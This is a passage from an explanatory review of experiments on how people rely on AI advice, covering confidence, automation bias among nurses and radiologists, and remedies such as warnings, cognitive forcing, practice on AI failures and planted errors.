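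People may not use a score if its meaning is unclear. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 75 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI answered "match" or "mismatch", and in half the trials it also gave the similarity of the faces as a percentage. The percentage raised people's accuracy by only about one point and did not help them reject the AI's wrong answers, but it made them more certain of their decisions overall.

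Yet the percentages could have helped people spot mistakes, because most of the AI's errors had scores close to its cut-off of 60% similarity. A "mismatch" at 58% was therefore much more doubtful than one at 20%. But people could see this only if they knew the cut-off and compared the percentage with it. Telling them plainly when the AI was unsure might have been more useful.

### An overall accuracy figure

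Kokje and colleagues also tested whether people do better if they know how accurate the AI is. In another experiment, 94 participants, recruited from universities, compared faces with help from an AI whose accuracy was stated as 95%, 70% or unknown. The AI was actually right about 93% of the time in all three conditions. Each participant worked under all three and also without AI.

People's odds of a right answer were 36% higher with the AI than without it when they didn't know its accuracy, 34% higher when its accuracy was 95% and 19% higher when it was 70%. The differences between the three were not statistically significant, so the result shows that people can manage without the accuracy figure but does not show that withholding it helps. In every condition, wrong advice made people much less accurate than right advice did.

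*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared showing people an AI's overall accuracy with also giving them information about its individual answers. 272 participants predicted whether Californians earned more than $80,000, based on details such as age, education and occupation. The AI was right on 80% of the 40 cases. The researchers trained a second model to find the kinds of people on whom the AI tended to be wrong. One group of participants then saw both the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for people similar to the person in each case.

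| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and its overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| The answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| The answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Behzad and colleagues conclude that any information about the AI's performance helps, but only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Participants may have learned little from the overall figure, since they had practised on ten cases and found out after each one whether they had been right. Similarly, in Bhattacharya and colleagues' lie-detection experiment, disclosing an AI's accuracy changed how much people relied on it only when the AI was worse than they had assumed.

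The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so it may have differed from the other groups in more than its lack of AI. The significance tests also compare each group that had AI with the group that didn't, not with the people who saw only the AI's answer.

The study also shows that information about single answers can mislead people. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's confidence was appropriately low on half of its mistakes and misleadingly high on the other half. People who saw its confidence, or its accuracy for similar people, rejected more of the low-confidence mistakes than people who saw only its answer, but accepted more of the high-confidence ones. Whether confidence scores help users overall therefore depends on how many mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

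### When information helps

Extra information about an AI's answer can help people catch a mistake only if that information looks different when the answer is wrong. A low confidence score or a missing storm symbol can alert people to a mistake, but a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis may read just like an argument for a right one. Designers can test this before putting an AI into use by checking whether people who see only the extra information can pick out the wrong answers.

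People also need to be able to find a better answer than the AI's. In Li and Steyvers's model, someone who can only guess should always follow the AI, so even perfect confidence scores would not help. In the dermatology study, wrong advice with a convincing explanation misled lay people but did not make physicians less accurate. The lead researcher, quoted by Columbia DBMI, thinks experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while other people may treat it as part of the evidence.

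The same physicians also deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own opinion, especially if a language model had explained the answer. This fits the apartment experiments, where being able to see how the model worked did not keep people from noticing its mistakes if they had already made their own estimate.

The more accurate an AI is, the more informative its confidence has to be for a person to improve on its answers. If Marta's AI were 95% accurate with an AUC of 0.76, then by the formula, her joint accuracy would be 95.0%, no better than copying the AI every time, because even its less confident answers would usually be more reliable than her own. With an AUC of 0.99, she would reach 96.9%, making about two-fifths fewer mistakes than the AI alone.

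## Does people's confidence in themselves follow how well the AI performs?

People's confidence in themselves follows the AI's performance only loosely. They are more confident in answers they give with an AI's help than in answers they give alone, and in one experiment their estimates of their own scores rose by about as much as the scores did. But they are almost as confident when the AI has misled them as when it has helped. Their confidence in their own ability seems to change little, whether the AI is good or bad.

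### Three beliefs that are easy to confuse

A person working with an AI can be confident in their own ability, in an answer they have just given with the AI's help, or in the AI itself. Suppose Ruth gets 70% of cases right alone and 78% with an AI that is 80% accurate. Her confidence should match those figures. If a new version of the AI is 95% accurate, she should become more confident in the AI and in the answers she gives with it, but her estimate of what she can do alone should stay at 70% because her own skill has not changed.

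### Handing control to a machine

In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could control it by hand or use three automatic controllers. They reported in 1994 that operators generally used the automation when they trusted it more than themselves, and took over when they trusted themselves more. An operator might therefore switch off a controller they trusted, or use one they distrusted because they expected to do even worse by hand.

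*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a dissertation on the same research, describes four experiments. In the second, a statistical model based on trust and self-confidence accounted for 61% to 87% of the variance in how much operators used the controllers. The model also allowed for each operator's bias, so the figures do not show how much trust and self-confidence explain alone. The third experiment gave a similar result with different faults, and the biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation. In the fourth, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

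People can also lack confidence in both themselves and the machine. Lee and See describe a driving study in which low trust in automated hazard signs, combined with low self-confidence, increased drivers' workload.

An AI's accuracy may matter less when people choose whether to turn it on than when they always see its advice. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that a small body of research on this choice has found that trust combined with self-confidence affects it, but has found no effect of accuracy or task difficulty.

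### Self-confidence when an aid gets better or worse

Holland and Neyedli also tested whether self-confidence follows an aid's reliability in their colour-judging experiment, which gave participants feedback after every round. The aid became more reliable for one group and less reliable for the other. Every ten rounds, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I am confident in my abilities to perform the task".

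Holland and Neyedli expected self-confidence to change early on, as people found out how good they were, and then level off. But they found no change over the experiment and no difference between the two groups. Participants' accuracy followed the aid's reliability, especially in the group whose aid got worse, but their trust in the aid did not.

Holland and Neyedli warn that such stable beliefs could lead to overconfidence, but participants may have been right to keep their self-confidence stable here. The colours were equally hard to tell apart throughout, so a participant who took the statement to be about their own eyesight had little reason to change their rating. Keeping it the same was a mistake only if they were rating their results with the aid. We can't tell from the experiment whether their self-confidence was justified, because participants always saw the aid's recommendation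 first and their accuracy without it was never measured. The paper also gives no test statistics for self-confidence, so it is hard to judge how large a change the study could have missed.

Self-confidence may also affect how people judge the aid. In the soil-testing experiments described earlier, which gave no feedback, the aid's reliability affected people's trust more when their self-confidence increased. Perhaps people who are surer of their own answers are more likely to judge an aid by whether it agrees with them.

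### Planning events with a chatbot's advice

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to list the steps they would take to organise events such as a staff retreat or a camping trip. Before and after each plan, participants rated their confidence in planning the event and in the AI's information about it. Everyone who saw advice for an event saw the same GPT-4 text, from which the researchers had secretly removed at least one important step.

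In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's advice, and they looked at it for 81% of the plans. They asked for it more often when they were confident in the AI and less often when they were confident in themselves, much like the operators in the pasteurisation plant. Afterwards, confidence in the AI had grown more among people who had asked for advice, and self-confidence had grown more among those who had declined it. But people chose for themselves whether to see the advice, so the advice may not have caused these differences.

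In the second experiment, the researchers randomly chose which of the 300 participants would see advice for the second and third of four events. The advice made people more confident in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it also made them more confident in themselves, but the evidence is weak because average self-confidence was the same with and without advice after adjusting for how confident people had been beforehand.

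People's earlier self-confidence predicted their later self-confidence slightly less well if they had seen advice than if they had not (p = 0.04). In the fitted model, advice slightly raised self-confidence among people who started with little and slightly lowered it among those who started with a lot. Seeing the advice made no difference to how confident people were about the fourth event, which everyone planned alone.

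The advice did change the plans. People who used it included 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for people who planned alone. But they included only 18% of the steps that the researchers had removed from the advice, compared with 25% for people who planned alone. GPT-4 both wrote the advice and scored the plans, so the scoring may have favoured text copied from the advice.

### Estimating a test score

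People's confidence in their results can change even if their confidence in their ability does not. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) asked about both in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*. They gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems of the kind used in law school admission tests. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, was open beside each problem, and participants had to message it at least once before answering.

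| Problems solved out of 20 | Estimate before the test | Estimate after the test | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants without AI | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 (from an earlier study) |
| Participants with ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |

Participants scored about 3.5 points more than the 3,543 people in the earlier study, who had worked without AI. They also overestimated their own scores by about 3.5 points. The paper rounds the first figure to three and the second to four. Participants also overestimated ChatGPT's score, but the spread of the answers shows that some people must have entered impossible scores above 20, which raises the average.

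If participants were as good at the problems as the people in the earlier study, they overestimated their unaided score by about two points. They also thought ChatGPT had added 4.9 points, when it had added about 3.5. More than half of their error may therefore have come from ordinary overconfidence in themselves, and the rest from overrating ChatGPT's help.

The second study tested this more directly by including a group without AI. It had 452 participants, and the researchers promised extra money for accurate estimates.

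| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Average confidence in right answers (0 to 100) | 86 | 78 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers (0 to 100) | 83 | 73 |

In this comparison, people overestimated their scores about as much with ChatGPT as without it. On average, ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 points and people's estimates of their scores by 3.5, so their confidence in their results rose with their performance. Fernandes and colleagues nonetheless describe performance and self-assessment as disconnected.

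The remaining overconfidence could still discourage people from checking. Participants with ChatGPT thought they had made about three mistakes but had made nearly seven. They were also more confident in their wrong answers than people without AI were in their right ones. However, their confidence was no worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, though in both groups it was only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.62 with ChatGPT, 0.61 without AI).

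Many people seem to have judged their answers largely by their opinion of ChatGPT. In the first study, 59% of participants said they relied on it heavily, for example by pasting in the questions and accepting its answers.

In both studies, participants who reported a better technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more. The correlation was only about 0.2, so it explained about 4% of the variance. Because participants rated their own understanding, the finding may partly reflect a general habit of rating oneself highly.

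### Why the Dunning–Kruger pattern disappeared

Overconfidence usually depends on skill. In the Dunning–Kruger effect, which the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning described in 1999, people who do badly at a task overestimate themselves most, while those who do well tend to underestimate themselves. Some researchers think the pattern is a statistical artefact, because people's estimates contain random errors and someone with a very low score has far more room to guess too high than too low.

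Fernandes and colleagues looked for the effect with a model in which

actual share right = Φ(skill)

estimated share right = Φ((skill + bias) / noise)

where Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a value. A positive bias raises everyone's estimates. Noise above 1 pulls estimates towards 50%, which raises those of weak performers and lowers those of strong ones. The effect therefore requires both a positive bias and noise above 1.

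In the data from people without AI in the earlier study, the bias was 0.23 and the noise 1.78. With ChatGPT, the bias was 0.45 and the noise 1.01. Putting these values into the formulas gives:

| Actual share right | Estimate without AI | Estimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 49% | 58% |
| 60% | 61% | 76% |
| 80% | 73% | 90% |

The pattern disappeared because strong performers became overconfident too. Weak performers did not get better at judging themselves. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people about equally skilled but left them unaware of how well they had done.

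The result also depends on the statistical model. In a simple comparison in the first study, the lowest scorers with ChatGPT still overestimated themselves by 4.5 points and the highest by only 1.7. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since someone who scores 16 out of 20 can't overestimate by more than four. In the second study, the noise was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it (interval 0.93 to 1.36), so a weaker effect may have remained.

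### Confidence when the chatbot is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, secretly controlled whether a chatbot's answers were right. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants in total and used seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

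Participants with the chatbot, which also ran on GPT-4o, could consult it as much as they liked. For each puzzle, a randomly chosen hidden instruction told it to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. Those without one solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers, 25 points more, and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong answers, 14 points less. (The abstract gives the second difference as 15 points.) These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, so its effect when people did consult it was probably larger.

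Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Part of the higher confidence was warranted. Assuming the chatbot was right on half the puzzles, people who had it solved about 51%, roughly five points more than people without it, but their confidence was 12 points higher. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article based on interviews with both researchers, says access to AI inflates certainty whether or not it is warranted.

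When people happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot, their confidence fell less than their scores did, if it fell at all. Going by the averages, each extra puzzle with a wrong chatbot answer lowered a person's score on the seven puzzles by about 5.6 percentage points. Their confidence fell by only 1.1 points, which could be due to chance, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 2.9 points.

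In the third experiment, 450 people online rated their confidence after every puzzle. Their confidence averaged 82% when the chatbot was available and 78% on a single puzzle without it, and it did not depend on whether the chatbot was right. Confidence still somewhat predicted whether people's answers were right, with each additional 10 points of confidence corresponding to 22% higher odds.

This confidence may have been reasonable, because people who knew ChatGPT from everyday use had little reason to expect it to fail on half of the puzzles. The experiments varied the advice from puzzle to puzzle, but the chatbot's overall accuracy was about the same for everyone, so the experiments can't show how a more accurate AI would affect people's confidence.

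### Why reports give both 73% and 80%

People followed the chatbot's wrong answers 79.8% of the time in the first experiment, and 73.2% of the time when all three experiments and a small extra online sample are pooled. This is why some accounts of the research give a figure of 80% and others 73%. The pooled figure is lower partly because it includes people whom Shaw and Nave paid for right answers and told how they were doing. These people followed wrong advice only 58% of the time.

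Both figures count only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. In the first experiment, people consulted it on 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In the Wharton Executive Education article, Nave contrasts it with using a calculator, where the person still directs the reasoning. But following a wrong answer does not prove that someone stopped thinking. People without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and many of them probably gave the same tempting answer, such as "ten cents", so some people who agreed with the chatbot would probably have made the same mistake without it. The 14-point fall in accuracy is better evidence of harm, because it excludes mistakes that people would have made by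 themselves.

### Time pressure, incentives and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some people earned 20 cents for each right answer, entered a $20 lottery and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The table shows people's accuracy on the puzzle without a chatbot and, for those who used the chatbot at least twice, their accuracy on the other puzzles.

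| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: no time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| Experiment 2: 30 seconds | 33% | 71% | 12% |
| Experiment 3: no incentives or feedback | 42% | 77% | 27% |
| Experiment 3: incentives and feedback | 64% | 85% | 41% |

Time pressure lowered people's accuracy in every condition, but the effect was smaller when the chatbot was right. People used the chatbot on 50% of puzzles when rushed and 54% when they had unlimited time, so time pressure did not make them use it more.

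With incentives and feedback, people rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. But their accuracy without a chatbot rose by 22 points, which suggests that much of the improvement came from trying harder at the puzzles. When the chatbot was wrong, its regular users still scored far below what people achieved alone. Shaw and Nave always combined the incentives with the feedback, so their experiment can't show which of the two helped.

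People in this group solved more puzzles, but their confidence did not rise and may have fallen slightly. Their confidence therefore came closer to their true accuracy, mainly because their accuracy improved.

### Overrating oneself and ignoring good advice

Too much confidence in an answer given with an AI's help can stop people from checking it, while overrating their own ability can make them reject advice they should take. In a 2023 experiment, Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju found that people who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on an AI. This supports the suspicion raised by the loan-application study.

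Suppose Ruth believes she is right 90% of the time but is actually right 70% of the time. She knows the AI is 80% accurate and has no other way to judge its answers. Given what she believes, she should keep her own answer whenever they disagree, which leaves her final answers 70% accurate. Improving the AI to 89% would not help her. Once its accuracy passed 90%, she would start taking its answer every time, and the accuracy of her final answers would rise by more than 20 percentage points.

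## What makes people catch more of an AI's mistakes?

People catch more of an AI's mistakes when something makes them think before accepting its answers, and sometimes when they are warned that it can be wrong, but neither approach works every time. People who are sceptical of AI also catch more mistakes, but they reject more right answers. Neither a small bonus nor practice at finding the AI's faults made a difference in the experiments that tried them.

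A reviewer can catch more mistakes by judging the AI's answers better or just by rejecting more of them. Suppose a remedy makes reviewers reject 10 percentage points more of an AI's wrong answers and 4 points more of its right ones. In 1,000 answers from a 70% accurate AI, they would catch 30 more mistakes and reject 28 more right answers. With a 95% accurate AI, they would catch five more mistakes and reject 38 more right answers. A remedy therefore has to improve people's judgement more to be worth using with a more accurate AI.

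### Sceptics and the effort of objecting

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves. Participants saw ten tables and said whether the AI's figure for each was right. The researchers scored only the answers for the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

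A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical ones accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more right ones. They were more accurate overall, and attitudes predicted accuracy better than age, sex or ethnicity did. (Beck and colleagues show the size of these differences only in charts.)

The sceptics' advantage may partly come from the design of the test. Because 57% of the scored figures were wrong, someone who rejected them all would have done better than someone who accepted them all. With an AI that is usually right, many of the sceptics' extra objections would be to correct answers. The researchers also didn't assign people's attitudes, so the experiment can't show that making people more sceptical would help.

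Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other half, but also fewer right ones. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%, p = 0.028), though this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, Beck and colleagues mention that these participants accepted more wrong figures, but not that they rejected fewer right ones.

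The extra work therefore mainly made people less willing to object. It may have improved some people's judgement, because anyone who looked for the correct figure could find that the AI had already given it. Beck and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, having one group look for mistakes and another correct them, so that objecting creates no extra work for the first group.

It made no meaningful difference whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong, although some participants may not have noticed the early mistakes. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect either. Payment may work better when it rewards finding mistakes. In *Bias in Algorithm‐Assisted Decision‐Making*, Li and Fan paid people to find and correct an algorithm's biased predictions, which reduced bias in the results.

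The type of mistake mattered far more than any of these changes. Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. Being more careful would not have helped much with these mistakes, because many participants probably didn't know what a right answer looked like.

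### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people diagnose an invented disease in three experiments, with 175, 198 and 243 participants. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. An AI gave its diagnosis for 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same 60:40 mix of colours. Participants then diagnosed 25 more samples without the AI.

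In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither. The later experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misdiagnosed samples with the mix that the AI misdiagnosed.

| Experiment and message | With the AI's advice | Afterwards, without it |
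|---|---|---|
| 1: no message | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, but never any AI advice | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising an AI's error rate is better than emphasising its accuracy, although the difference between the two messages in the first experiment was not statistically significant. The clearest difference was between people who read "20% wrong" and people who read no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the samples with advice.

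The general warning worked in the second experiment but had little effect on people using the AI in the third, which repeated the second with new participants. Even with the warning, people using the AI were eight times as likely to misdiagnose the samples it got wrong as people without an AI. Over all 60 samples, they made about four mistakes on average, compared with two for people without an AI.

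Vicente and Matute argue that the warning in the third experiment still protected people after the AI was gone. Their evidence is that warned people no longer did significantly worse than people who had never had advice, whereas unwarned people did. This evidence is weak because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

Where warnings did help, they made people better at telling wrong advice from right. In the first two experiments, people who read a warning followed less wrong advice than people who didn't, and made about as few mistakes when the AI was right. That may be because the task was easy. Anyone who looked properly at a sample could usually see the answer, so they had little reason to reject right advice. On a task where people are unsure of the answer, a warning could lead them to reject right advice more often.

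People also followed the AI's wrong advice when they knew roughly how often it was wrong. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who used the AI said they had noticed mistakes, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%.

The two earlier experiments on warnings also had conflicting results. A general warning helped the people searching for Ts in Matzen and colleagues' study, but the Paderborn researchers found no benefit. Repeating a warning may annoy people who already know that AI makes mistakes. Respondents to a survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) disliked vague phrases such as "AI can make mistakes", though such phrases may still have an effect.

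### Making people think before they accept

Doctors sometimes use checklists or pause before settling on a diagnosis, so that they don't just go with their first impression. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether these measures also stop people from accepting an AI's wrong answers.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The three forcing designs required participants to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked out the right ingredient. The figures for when the AI was right are calculated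 from the other rows.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers on meals the AI got wrong, but people with the AI still did much worse on those meals than people without one. None of the three designs was significantly better than the others.

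Forcing made people both more selective and more reluctant to follow the AI. They chose the ingredient the AI suggested when it was wrong 48% of the time, down from 64% without forcing, and when it was right only about five points less often. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, which is still poor.

Forcing did not significantly improve people's accuracy across all the meals, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If the effects stayed the same size, forcing would reduce people's accuracy with any AI that was more than about 79% accurate.

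Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between catching mistakes and keeping users happy. The better evidence for it is that people who liked and trusted their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Participants' ratings of the forcing designs are weaker evidence. Participants rated these designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they were not significantly less willing to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78) and did not trust the AI significantly less.

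The researchers also report that forcing was more helpful to people who enjoy demanding mental work than to those who don't. Both groups became better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 and 17 points. Only those who enjoy such work became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

Newer tests suggest that whether forcing works depends on the setting. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can increase mental effort and make people perform worse.

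### Practising on the AI's failures

People who don't know how an AI fails might catch more of its mistakes if they practise on its failures. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI gave its answer and highlighted the words that led to it. The AI was right on eight of the first ten reviews and eight of the last ten.

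Between the two sets, 177 participants did a debugging exercise on eight other reviews. They corrected the AI's highlights, said whether its answer was right, and then learned what they had missed. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

| People who did the exercise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many of ten answers the AI got right | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Final answers right | 67% | 63% |
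| Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | 38% | 30% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when only they were right | 36% | 39% |

After the exercise, people still underestimated the number of answers the AI got right by about two. The exercise also didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Even before it, they were almost as likely to switch to a wrong answer as to a right one. Afterwards, they followed right advice less often but followed wrong advice no less often than before.

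One likely problem is that the AI was wrong on half of the eight practice reviews, compared with 20% of the others, so people who already underrated it saw it make more mistakes than usual. But the exercise may not have caused the decline, because the changes in the groups that did it were not significantly different from those in the group that didn't.

Training would probably work better if it taught people to recognise particular mistakes without exaggerating how common they are. Trainers could show many examples of these mistakes and state the AI's true error rate.

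### Responding to how much the user trusts the AI

Warnings and forcing are usually the same for everyone, even people who already reject too much advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) instead changed what the AI showed based on how much the person trusted it at that moment. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person answered 30 questions, first alone and then with the AI's advice. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

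Trust affected how readily people took the AI's advice. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they later accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it wasn't. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% if it wasn't.

The adaptive AI gave reasons for its answer when a person's trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, but one used Llama 3.1, a small language model from 2024, for the science questions. The table shows what people in that experiment did when their trust was low or high.

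| | Ordinary AI | Adaptive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right answers, low trust | 65% | 44% |
| Accepted wrong answers, high trust | 56% | 42% |
| Sum of both error rates, low and high trust together | 84% | 68% |
| Final answers right, low and high trust together | 58% | 68% |

People can err by rejecting the AI's right answers or by following its wrong ones. Accepting more advice of every kind would make the first error rarer and the second more common, so the sum of the two error rates shows whether people became more selective. With the ordinary AI, people followed right answers about 16 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With the adaptive AI, the gap was 32 points, so their judgement seems to have improved. Giving the same explanations all the time generally helped less.

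Making people wait also helped in some cases. People with high trust made better decisions when they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer. For people with low trust, seeing the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the answer had no clear benefit.

These experiments had only 20 to 30 people per group. The comparisons also cover only moments of low or high trust, and the explanations may have changed who reached those levels. In ordinary use, people rarely learn the right answer immediately or rate their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from what happened on earlier questions, but none of their methods reliably identified low or high trust.

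High trust is also justified when the AI is much more accurate than the user. In that case, giving the user reasons to doubt the AI could make the user's answers worse.

### Planting mistakes on purpose

An employer could add known mistakes to an AI's work, see whether reviewers catch them, and remove them afterwards. Beck and colleagues propose checks of this kind for future experiments. Researchers already use planted mistakes to study how people work with chatbots. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes people who rely too much on a chatbot as likely to skim replies and copy them whole, while more careful users copy only the parts they need.

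Planted mistakes could also make real ones seem more common. The reviewer in the earlier signal-detection example has a d′ of 1.5 and considers a missed error and a needless objection equally bad. In 1,000 outputs from a 98% accurate AI, this reviewer catches fewer than one of the 20 errors on average. Adding 89 outputs with planted errors would make about 10% of the outputs wrong. A reviewer who adjusted to that rate would catch about five of the real errors, but would also reject about 13 correct outputs instead of fewer than one.

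The reviewer in this example objects more often but is no better at telling mistakes from correct work, since d′ stays at 1.5. Planted mistakes could also improve that ability if they kept people attentive, or if feedback taught people what to look for. The planted mistakes would have to resemble the AI's real ones. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study usually missed rule-based errors. Planting swapped digits would have been poor practice for finding those errors, and would have made the participants look better at checking than they were.

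### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each catch half of an AI's mistakes and object to 10% of its right answers. If they judge independently and either can reject an answer, together they catch 75% of the mistakes but reject 19% of the right answers. The pair objects more often than one reviewer would, but is also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their combined d′, which measures this ability, is about 1.55, compared with 1.28 for one reviewer.

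Having two reviewers helps less if both make the same mistakes, which is likely when both see the AI's answer first. Beck and colleagues note that people who check the same AI suggestion may agree because it influenced them all, and their agreement can make the work look more accurate than it is.

Hiding the AI's answer from the second reviewer makes their judgement more independent, but they won't necessarily catch more mistakes. In Berger and colleagues' hybrid confirmation tree, the second reviewer let more of the AI's mistakes through than people who had seen its advice.

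## Do the findings hold for professionals and for AI agents that do whole tasks?

The findings partly hold. Wrong advice misleads doctors and nurses as well as online workers, and programmers miss most of the hidden defects in an agent's code. But a large screening trial and one company's records do not show more mistakes getting through overall. Few studies of professionals have compared a more accurate AI with a less accurate one, so it is uncertain whether professionals get worse at checking as AI improves.

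### What laboratory studies leave out

Most of the experiments described so far used volunteers or online workers, who spent an hour or so on an unfamiliar task and whose mistakes harmed nobody. A radiologist knows far more about the task, could harm a patient by making a mistake, and may use the same system for years. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

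These differences could change the results in either direction. Experts can recognise more mistakes, and serious consequences make checking more worthwhile, but months of good results could lead people to check without paying attention.

The AI in most experiments is also wrong much more often than a system people would choose to use at work. Researchers have little choice, because they would need 20,000 judgements to observe 100 mistakes by an AI that is 99.5% accurate.

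### Wrong advice to nurses and radiologists

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant looked at the vital signs and lab results of ten patients and rated, from 0 to 10, how concerned they were that each would need emergency care. Some had no AI help, while others saw an AI's prediction of how likely an emergency was, its notes on the relevant data, or both.

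According to the university, accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, but performance fell by more than 100% when the AI was most wrong. Good performance meant showing more concern for emergency patients and less for the others, so a fall of more than 100% presumably means that participants worried more about stable patients than about emergency patients.

The notes had little effect, even when they did not support the prediction. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said the prediction "swept everything else away". The experiment compared right and wrong predictions, not AIs of different overall accuracy. Only 12 participants were licensed nurses, so the results are also better evidence about students than about professionals.

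Experience helps professionals resist an AI's wrong suggestions, but not enough to prevent many mistakes. In the 2023 mammogram experiment described earlier, very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, also measured how strongly radiologists leaned towards suggestions that overstated the danger. The average was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that nobody's treatment depended on the ratings.

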